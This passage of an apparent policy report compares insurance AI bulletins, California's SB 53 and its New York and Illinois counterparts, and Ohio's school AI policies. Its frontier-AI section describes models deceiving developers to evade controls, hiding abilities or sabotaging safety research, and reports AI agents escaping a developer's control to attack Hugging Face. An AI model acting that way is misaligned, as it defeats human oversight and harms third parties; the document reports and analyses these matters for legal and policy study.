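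California may add its own rules. Its insurance department is surveying insurers on their use of AI, with answers due December 30, 2026, and has scheduled a public workshop for December 15, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will then decide whether consumers need further safeguards.

### Why the bulletin changed so little

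The NAIC's standing association of commissioners probably helps explain why the bulletin is so uniform across states, but it does not guarantee uniformity. The commissioners who adopted the bulletin had helped write it, or at least had colleagues who did, and they meet several times a year. Yet the NAIC also wrote a model law on data security, which states did not adopt uniformly. In April 2026 Michael Peterson, a Virginia regulator, told an NAIC committee that 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of the law's section on reporting breaches, and that the requirements had become fragmented. The NAIC now plans a reporting portal with a single form to cover all the variations.

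The main difference is probably that the data security law had to pass legislatures, where companies, consumer groups and individual members could ask for amendments. A commissioner can issue a bulletin without going through that process. The blanks in the text also allow for differences between states' laws that would otherwise require rewriting. Since the bulletin adds no duties, the industry had less reason to fight over its wording in each state, as it did over student privacy laws.

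Shared examinations also help. An insurer that sells in 30 states would rather answer one set of questions than 30, and examiners already use common handbooks. Under the supplement, a state may accept answers that an insurer has already given another state. The pilot states were to hold monthly calls to avoid duplicate requests, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*.

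Accreditation explains less of the bulletin's spread. The NAIC accredits state insurance departments, and to stay accredited a state must have certain laws in force, mostly on insurers' solvency. Other states rely on an accredited department's financial examinations, which spares the state's insurers from repeated ones, so legislators have a strong reason to copy those laws closely. The AI bulletin is not among the required laws, so a commissioner can ignore it without risking accreditation. Accreditation may have helped indirectly, because the corporate governance act that the bulletin cites is required, and departments already had a state version to put in the blank the bulletin leaves for that citation.

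The adopted versions are also alike partly because Colorado and New York, which wanted stricter rules, wrote their own instead of amending the NAIC's bulletin. The supplement gives the remaining states another way to differ, since each may change or add questions. Insurers' answers are confidential, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how far the states have diverged.

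## Frontier AI: company safety frameworks in California and New York law

Insurers can base their programs for governing AI use on guidance from NIST and the insurance commissioners. Starting in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, published their own safety frameworks explaining how they would handle the worst risks of their technology. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that reuse much of California's text.

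### What the companies promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both consist largely of conditional promises. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The company itself sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards.

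Governments then collected similar promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House they would have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), report publicly on what their models can do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

Developers went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, counts 20 signers. No government could penalize a company for breaking either set of promises.

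### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law went well beyond what the companies had offered to do. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency. Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to match that recommendation, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

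SB 53 then lost some of its stricter provisions. CSIS reports that a requirement to hire outside evaluators entered the bill in July and was missing from the final text. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Under another, companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models instead of publishing those assessments.

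*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes him as saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

### What SB 53 requires

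SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or has started to. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold can miss capable models, because a developer that trains an equally capable model efficiently enough to stay below it falls outside the law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions.

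The legislature said it was turning a voluntary practice into a duty. According to the act's opening findings, in AGORA's copy, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it *approaches* ten subjects. These include risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight during internal use. They also include how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, though the act does not name NIST.

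The table compares the earlier promises with the duties in SB 53.

| What companies had promised | What SB 53 requires of large developers | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | How demanding it is |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul) | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds | Where the thresholds lie |
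| Hold back a model whose risks it cannot control (Seoul) | Describe how it reviews safeguards before a release | Whether to release the model |
| Test models internally and externally (White House) | Publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Whether outsiders take part |
| Protect unreleased weights (White House) | Describe its security practices | How strong they are |
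| Report what models can do (White House) | Publish each model's intended uses and restrictions | How much detail to give |
| Mark AI-generated content (White House) | Nothing | Whether and how to do it |

A developer loses some of this discretion once it puts a promise in its framework. SB 53 does not require developers to hold back a dangerous model, but a developer that promises to do so in its framework is legally required to keep that promise.

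Developers also have to publish a transparency report with each new model. They can include it in a system card, the safety document that large companies were already releasing. They send summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

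- unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

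SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), critics object that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The objection holds for contractors, and for employees in other jobs who want to warn of a danger when no rule has been broken. It is weaker when an employee sees the company break its own framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal and California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, protects any employee who reports a violation of law.

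Only the attorney general can seek the act's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the act for hiding one.

### New York's amended act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and defined large developers by their spending on computing. The amendments Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the deployment ban. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

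The New York Legislature's amended text closely follows California's SB 53. The sentence in SB 53 that creates the duty to publish a framework has 43 words before its list of subjects. New York kept 42 of those words in the same order, changed "approaches" to "handles" and added "in detail". The list of subjects is the same. New York also copied California's finding that developers had already made frameworks a best practice.

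The small edits could matter. A company that must describe *in detail* how it *handles* outside standards will find it harder to comply by simply saying that it consults them. New York also gives companies less freedom to set their own schedule for reporting internal risks, because the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

Other differences are larger, and Illinois has made some of its own.

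| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency in charge | Emergency services | Financial services | Emergency management |

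New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and share the cost of running the program. Its new office within the Department of Financial Services can issue rules requiring developers to publish or report more, so the state may be able to tighten its requirements without new legislation. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

### The other copies

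In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the spread of California's text a "Sacramento effect" and list bills in six more states. Massachusetts's S 2630 reproduces the California text. In June 2026, CSIS still placed it in the early stages of discussion, and it does not appear to have become law since.

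In February 2026, Illinois legislators filed two copies of California's SB 53, HB 4799 in the House and SB 3312 in the Senate. HB 4799 even borrowed California's plan for a public computing cluster, changing the name from CalCompute to ILCompute (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026). SB 53 already exempts information about incidents from public records requests, although Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe that exemption as an addition in the Illinois bills.

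HB 4799 went to the House Rules Committee on February 6 and seems to have stayed there. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) shows what appears to be SB 3312 in committee later that month. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, a bill with the same title. Dougherty (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and that legislators estimate Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market.

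The main change in Illinois's SB 315 is the yearly audit by an independent firm, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says Illinois improved on California by requiring an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates to them and quarterly summaries for directors, but California's SB 53 already requires all three.

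Utah's HB 286, Tennessee's SB 2171 (HB 1898 in the House) and Nebraska's LB 1083 combined frontier rules with protections for children, including a duty to publish a child protection plan. None seems to have passed. All three legislatures ended their regular sessions by spring, and *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists only California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier laws. Michigan's HB 4668, which is closer to New York's original act, was not near approval in June.

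The bill that copied California's most closely stalled, while Illinois passed a version with a costly addition, so how closely a bill followed California's text does not explain whether it passed. The size of a state's AI industry and the party in power are more plausible explanations, though six bills are too few to test them.

### The first accusations against a company

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. According to the model's system card, OpenAI did this as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

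The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards applied in narrower circumstances, though it admitted to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous".

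The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over this complaint, so no court has decided how to read an unclear framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework. A judge who agreed with the Midas Project could fine OpenAI even if the company had honestly misread its own framework.

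A more serious event followed in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice later sued, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

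Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state nevertheless said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. The act's wording makes that answer understandable. The act lists unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control under catastrophic risk, but only as ways of causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt. The remaining clause, on deceptive models, requires a judgment about how much the risk has increased. New York copied these definitions, so an attack like this might go unreported there too unless the new office requires more.

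Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were asking whether OpenAI had followed its framework during the attack, since the framework calls for safeguards when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

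Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November and accused it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. New York likewise relied partly on a general consumer law in its case against Illuminate. California could still raise a breach of SB 53 through the unfair competition law, which is also the likely route for enforcing SOPIPA. The unfair competition law covers misleading claims too, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control. Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 itself by early December 2026.

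### Whether the law only freezes current practice

Critics can object that laws like SB 53 require companies to do what they were already doing. Brookings writes that much of the act codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, though it counts leveling the playing field as a benefit. CSIS finds that the state proposals that mirrored industry practice became law and the more demanding ones did not. SB 53 also lets companies use their existing system cards as transparency reports.

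Supporters reply that companies can now be fined for breaking their promises. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly argues that legislators know too little to write good technical rules, so they should let companies design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence, and have the state check it.

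The fine alone is a weak deterrent. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework. Illuminate's settlements with three states totaled about five times that maximum. An attorney general could count several violations, but the act doesn't explain how.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. One developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely, while another promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. If neither arranges any tests, the first owes up to $1 million and the second has probably complied with its framework. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project suggests the same incentive, since a company can clear up an ambiguous promise by narrowing it.

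Despite this objection, the laws make two changes that may matter more than the fine. First, a developer that had never published a framework must now do so, and no large developer can withdraw its framework altogether. Second, breaking a promise becomes a violation of law, so employees who report it gain protection and the attorney general has grounds to demand documents.

Verifying compliance is the weakest part of the design. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI's case supports this, because the attack came to light after the victim noticed it. Illinois's audits should help from 2028, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework cannot object that the framework is weak.

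California has moved toward audits without requiring them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists two newer state laws. Under one, the state credentials auditors that developers may choose to hire. The other will set up a registry of AI auditors in 2029. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by mid-November on mandatory independent verification.

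### Whether companies can weaken their frameworks

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. New York copied this clause too.

The 30 days start when the company makes the change. A company could drop a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the revised framework on March 31. The model's transparency report might reveal the change sooner, because the report must summarize what the company did to meet its framework. A court might hold the company to the version on its website at the time of the release, but the act does not specify which version is binding between the change and its publication.

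Companies have loosened their frameworks before and after the law. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its promise to hold off on training stronger models if its safeguards were not ready, and replaced it with public goals and regular risk reports.

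Anthropic's revision may not have counted as a change to the framework that SB 53 makes binding, because shortly before the act took effect, the company had published a separate compliance framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The act doesn't prevent this, so other developers could also put modest promises in the document that the state enforces and keep their more ambitious ones voluntary.

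SB 53 can still apply to voluntary documents, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that broke its voluntary policy while publicly claiming to follow it could be fined.

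## Schools: from a non-profit's toolkit to Ohio's required district policies

Under California's SB 53, companies write the safety frameworks they must follow. School boards, by contrast, often base their AI policies on a text from a non-profit, a state education department or a company that supplies policies to boards. In 2025 Ohio's legislature ordered every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, but did not specify what the policies should contain. The organizations that write model policies therefore have considerable influence over how Ohio's pupils and teachers may use AI.

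### TeachAI's toolkit

In their advice on AI, state education departments cite TeachAI more often than any other non-government source. TeachAI is a non-profit that started in 2023 with help from Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools. TeachAI wrote its toolkit with Code.org and a third non-profit, Digital Promise. The toolkit includes a guidance template that school systems can copy or adapt.

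Large technology companies fund Code.org, and the reporter Natasha Singer's 2026 book *Coding Kids* documents these companies' influence on what schools teach. This doesn't show that they paid for the toolkit, but some of them sell AI to schools, which is a reason to read its advice on adopting AI with some care.

### What state guidance borrows

Oregon published the first state guidance on AI in schools in August 2023, and most states have followed. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, a November 2026 study by six University of Washington researchers, covers the latest guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all. Hawaii's guidance is 2 pages long and Illinois's is 408. Two of the researchers checked each document against 30 questions, most yes-or-no, such as whether it discusses bias or advises on choosing vendors. The team also traced 5,351 references to 328 sources.

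Five sources each appear in at least half of the 36 documents: the federal student records law, FERPA (29 documents), TeachAI (28), the US Department of Education (28), the federal law on children's online privacy (27) and ISTE, an association for education technology (20). Code.org and Digital Promise each appear in 16. The documents share few other sources, and two-thirds of the sources appear in only one document.

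The researchers measured this with Jaccard similarity, counting shared sources instead of shared runs of words. The average was 0.13. The median document cites 19 sources, and two documents that each cite 19 and share four would score 4/34, or 0.12. States in the same region were no more alike than states in different regions.

States can borrow heavily and still get a low score. If two states copied the same TeachAI template and each added 18 references of its own, they would share one source out of 37 and score 0.03. The documents' wording is better evidence. Wyoming uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The researchers also found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrase count overstates the copying, because a single copied sentence of 30 words contains 21 such phrases. Even so, copying seems easier to find here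 than among AI bills, perhaps because a department that publishes advice does not have to fit it into a legal code or bargain over amendments.

States also cite one another, but seldom to borrow. Twenty-one documents contain 61 citations of other states' work, and 53 of these appear only in a footnote, a reference list or a list of resources. In the other eight, a state explicitly adopts something specific from another. For example, North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI, and Ohio used Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, in which people do the thinking before and after they use the tool. A few early publishers receive most of the citations, but only four states cite California, which published second.

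No AI-specific framework appears in more than eight documents, so NIST's AI RMF has reached schools much less than TeachAI's toolkit has. It can also be hard to apply. A district that fills in Alabama's template promises to keep a register of AI systems that are "Not in compliance with the NIST framework". The framework sets no pass mark, so the district could not easily tell which systems belong in the register.

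### Whether states write for their own pupils

The researchers tested whether states emphasize what their own schools need and found that they mostly don't. States with more rural pupils, English learners or pupils with disabilities were no more likely to discuss those groups. Spending per pupil and the party balance of the legislature made no significant difference to the topics tested. The exception was Native American pupils, whose median share of enrollment was 10.3 percent in states that discuss tribal communities and 0.4 percent in the others.

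The exception is probably real. About one in 16 tests should look significant by chance, but a result this strong (p = 0.001) would appear by chance in only about one of every 60 sets of 16 tests. The other 15 results are less informative than they look. For example, 33 of the 36 documents mention professional development, so the test of whether richer states are more likely to mention it compares a large group with about three jurisdictions.

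Twenty-two documents credit the people or groups who worked on them. Fifteen states credit teachers, five credit students and none credit parents, although 83 percent of all the documents address families. The researchers found no teachers' union among the authors. Of the 22 documents, 21 cite a non-profit but only seven list one as a contributor, so TeachAI and its partners seem to influence states mainly through what they publish.

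The study's yes-or-no coding counts one sentence on bias the same as a whole chapter. The study covers only the latest version of each document, so it cannot show when a passage first appeared. Oregon and Washington have had more time than other states to be cited, and the study does not adjust for this. It also does not examine whether any district followed the advice.

The first author, Shahan Ali Memon, disclosed that he served on an advisory group for Washington's education department and co-wrote that state's guidance, one of the most cited documents in the study. At least four of the eight explicit adoptions draw on Washington, and the researchers reclassified two of those as explicit only on a second reading. Both changes look right, since Wisconsin describes its material as "borrowed from" Washington and Wyoming uses the phrase "As adapted from". But a single author made these judgments,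 and a coder from outside the team would have removed the doubt.

### Ohio's law

Ohio put its mandate in House Bill 96, the 2025 state budget. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3301.24 Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) gave the state education department until December 31, 2025, to write a model policy covering appropriate use of AI by students and staff. It also required each school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and STEM school to adopt a policy by July 1, 2026, and allowed them to choose the state's model.

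The section does not prescribe the policy's content, require state approval or set a penalty for missing the deadline. A board could probably comply by banning AI outright, or with one sentence that leaves the matter to teachers. AI for Education's *Ohio Mandates AI Policy in K-12*, a company blog post, says that local policies must align with the state's framework, but the law contains no such condition. Legislators were more specific about phones, which the same budget required districts to ban during the school day, as Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) reports.

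Andrew Brenner, who chairs the state Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how they would use AI. The law suits that aim because it requires districts to decide but leaves the choice to them. The legislature also told the department to collect data on how schools use AI, which could show which districts have no policy. That may put some pressure on those districts even though the law sets no penalty, because districts, like the companies in Parrillo's study, deal with the same agency year after year.

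### Where Ohio's model policy came from

Ohio started with a different toolkit from TeachAI's. In February 2024 InnovateOhio, a state initiative, and the AI Education Project (aiEDU), a non-profit, announced a set of AI resources for the state's schools. According to the Dayton Daily News' *Ohio schools have until July to adopt AI policy*, the toolkit contained an introduction to AI, tools to try, material on ethics, classroom activities and a ten-week course. Most of that is teaching material, but the state says the toolkit also helped districts develop policies and calls it a foundation of its model policy.

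Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, was heavily involved in the toolkit. He later convened a coalition of educators, businesses, non-profits and officials, which published a strategy in November 2024 recommending that each district form an AI workgroup, adopt an AI policy and train its staff. In 2025 the legislature required districts to adopt a policy, and the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) released the model policy on December 30, one day before its deadline.

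The model policy in the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) cites three further sources for its definitions. Its definition of AI comes from the 2020 federal act, whose wording several California bills share. Its definition of generative AI comes from Kent State University's rule on cheating and plagiarism, and its definition of an AI tool from a sample policy by the Ohio School Boards Association.

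These definitions fit together poorly. Kent State's covers only internet-based programs that use large language models, so it excludes a program that generates images on a pupil's own laptop. This probably matters little in practice, because most of the model policy's rules apply to "AI tools", which the school boards association defined broadly.

The workgroup is the easiest recommendation to follow from one document to the next.

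| Date | Document | What it provides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Coalition's strategy | Each district should form an AI workgroup | Advice |
| 2025 | House Bill 96 | Nothing on workgroups | Requires only a policy |
| December 2025 | State model policy | The district convenes a workgroup or widens the task of an existing one | Optional text |
| June 2026 | Akron's policy | The superintendent sets up a workgroup that meets at least four times a year | Board policy |
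| June 2026 | Cleveland's policy | A workgroup of staff, faculty, students, local colleges and businesses | Board policy |

Akron and Cleveland made the workgroup a local rule, though the state never required it. The model policy's list of workgroup members includes students, businesses and colleges but not parents. Under the model policy, districts should keep parents informed and give them chances to comment.

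### What the model leaves open

The model policy contains a few firm rules. Staff and students may not use tools that the district has not approved. Teachers may not set an assignment that requires a tool the district can't provide. AI-generated work must not replace a student's own, and nobody may use AI for bullying. Much of the rest describes what people *should* do.

The coalition had asked for "Clearly defined uses of AI by students and staff", but the model policy leaves each teacher to set expectations for an assignment. This is sensible, since an essay in one class and a coding exercise in another may need different rules, but it gives a district little to enforce. Under the model policy, districts should also specify procedures for investigating suspected cheating, so a board that adopts the text unchanged still has to write those procedures.

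The law firm KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) points out that the model policy also omits AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. It cites a 2023 study led by Stanford researchers in which detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3 percent of essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English test. The model policy neither allows nor limits the use of detector scores as evidence of cheating.

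KJK considers special education the widest gap, because of a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. The case involved a dyslexic student in Tennessee who graduated with a 3.4 grade average. To write a paper, he dictated a topic, pasted the transcript into a program such as ChatGPT, and ran the paper it generated through Grammarly. The court held that the school had denied him the education that federal law guarantees, because his accommodations, only some of which were AI tools, did the work for him instead of teaching him to read.

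The model includes special education staff in the workgroup but does not distinguish between AI that helps a pupil learn a skill and AI that hides the pupil's lack of that skill. KJK sells policy reviews, so it has a commercial reason to stress such gaps, but it seems right about this one. A district that adopted the model word for word would still be bound by the ruling, and its policy would give it little help in complying.

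### What districts adopted

By September 2026, districts in central Ohio were each implementing the requirement in their own way (Haq, 2026, *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?*). Two large districts in the north-east show how different the results can be. Cleveland's board voted unanimously on June 23 for a policy with entire sections that match the state's model, the news site Signal Cleveland reported. The district requires its IT department to approve each tool and blocks unapproved ones on its Wi-Fi network.

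Akron's board had voted a day earlier. According to Signal Akron, it worked from a template by Neola, a company that supplies policy text to school boards, and the policy is specific on several points that the state's model leaves open.

| Subject | State model | Akron's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | The district should communicate which tools it has approved | The district keeps a public inventory |
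| Personal data | Tools must meet existing privacy and security policies | Nobody may enter it until the district has verified that the tool protects it and will not use it to train public models |
| AI detectors | No rule | A detector cannot be the only basis for accusing a student |
| Reports | None required | The school board receives one every year |
| Penalties | Existing discipline policies | Up to expulsion for students and dismissal for staff |

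The rules become much more enforceable at the step in the last row. Ohio's AI section sets no penalty for a board that adopts no policy, but Akron can expel a student who breaks its board's policy.

Akron's policy discourages open-source AI models because data shared with them might end up training later programs. This provision looks mistaken, because that risk depends on who runs the software and on what terms. A district that ran an open model on its own servers would not have to share any data. If the provision came from Neola's template, other districts may have adopted it too.

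Two other Ohio districts' policies on Neola's website, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ("AI")* (2024) and *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ("AI")* (2025), have the same number and the same opening paragraphs. Both share a sentence with the state's model about preparing students for success and encouraging innovation. The boards first adopted these policies before the state released its model and revised them afterwards, in March and April 2026. Neola most likely added the state's wording to its template and the boards accepted the update, though Neola's text could also have come first. A district that chose Neola over the state's model may still have ended up with some of the same wording.

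Columbus, the state's largest district, adopted its policy on March 31. WOSU's *Columbus City Schools to consider new AI policy giving teachers discretion* (2026) reports that the draft repeated the model policy's language about keeping people at the core of AI decisions and let teachers decide whether students could use AI on an assignment. According to KJK, the district made Microsoft's Copilot its main AI service and does not authorize consumer chatbots for student information. Mad River, a district near Dayton, had been working on its policy for about three years. Over three sessions with the county's educational service center, which supports local districts, it wrote a playbook with approved tools and examples of good and bad uses.

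In Cleveland, the people Signal Cleveland interviewed wanted more detail. Victor Lee, a Stanford researcher, approved of the policy's breadth but wanted it to specify what "AI literacy" meant for students and teachers. Amara Owens, a student about to start tenth grade, could not tell whether teachers would be required or just allowed to use AI. Chris Serio, an English teacher, thought students should pass a competence test before using AI. He also said that an AI feedback tool in the district's English curriculum regularly flags work as plagiarism when he knows the student wrote it. The state's model policy does not address this problem.

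### Whether Ohio was first

Tennessee acted before Ohio, enacting a law in 2024 that requires local school boards and charter schools to adopt policies on how students and staff use AI for instruction and assignments, starting with the 2024–25 school year. KJK, AI for Education, Tech & Learning and WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) are therefore wrong to call Ohio the first state with such a requirement. In 2025, Axios more accurately called Ohio one of the first.

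Ohio requires school districts to adopt AI policies but has no statewide policy of its own, although WHIO also reported that it was the first state to implement one. Ohio may have been the first state to order its education department to write a policy that districts could adopt to comply.

Because of this mistake, an event history analysis of how these mandates spread would start a year late and miss one of the two known adopters if it relied on press reports.

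### Montana's boilerplate

In fall 2025, the Montana School Boards Association gave districts model AI guidelines with no deadline for adopting them. GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) calls the language "boilerplate." In June 2026, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to adopt or change.

In both states, an outside organization drafted the text and local boards edited it. Ohio's boards probably moved faster because they had a deadline. A deadline can also reduce editing, because a board that has to vote by July 1 has a reason to adopt the text that is ready. But three Montana districts are too few to show that boards without a deadline write better policies, and Mad River and Akron did their own work under Ohio's mandate.

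### Help for small districts and influence for a few writers

Many districts need the help. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 85 percent of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 18 percent of educators had received formal guidance from administrators. CoSN's survey on privacy also found that staff time is short. A rural district without a lawyer can adopt Ohio's model policy in one meeting and gain rules on approved tools and student data that it might not have written for years.

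The mandate seems to have helped a large district as well. Christopher Lockhart, who runs technology for Columbus's schools and led their effort to comply, told Tech & Learning that the state had supplied good resources for years but had never pushed schools to decide. His account covers only one district.

The drawback is that a few organizations write the guidance for many schools. The University of Washington researchers describe states as outsourcing part of their thinking to TeachAI and its partners. They connect this with guidance that treats AI as urgent for students' careers and promises "personalized learning" without defining it or giving evidence that it works. Career urgency and personalized learning each appear in 86 percent of the documents.

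The evidence that TeachAI caused this emphasis is weak. State politicians had their own reasons for it, and Husted argued in 2024 that students should learn about AI before entering the workforce. The coding also gives a passing mention of jobs the same weight as a chapter. Two other 2026 studies of state guidance, by McCune and colleagues and by Rasheed, found that states mainly frame AI as a risk to manage. The concern about who gets to contribute has better support, since the credits name no parents and the researchers found no union among the authors.

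Groups left out of state guidance have begun to write their own model policies. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) includes a sample district policy, contract language, and resolutions that a local school committee can use to impose a moratorium on AI that students use directly. It also calls AI literacy, which has its own section in Ohio's model policy, a "Trojan Horse". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, from the conservative parents' group Moms for Liberty, lists protecting parental rights and student privacy first among its purposes. *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools* (Wintersmith and Rath, 2026) reports that the Parabola Center released a sample policy in November 2026 to help school communities vet AI products.

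Ohio's law allows a board to adopt any of these texts in place of the state's, so a district that objects to the state's approach can replace it without writing a policy from scratch. Such a district may still use the state's text, because the law names it and it comes with the department's help.

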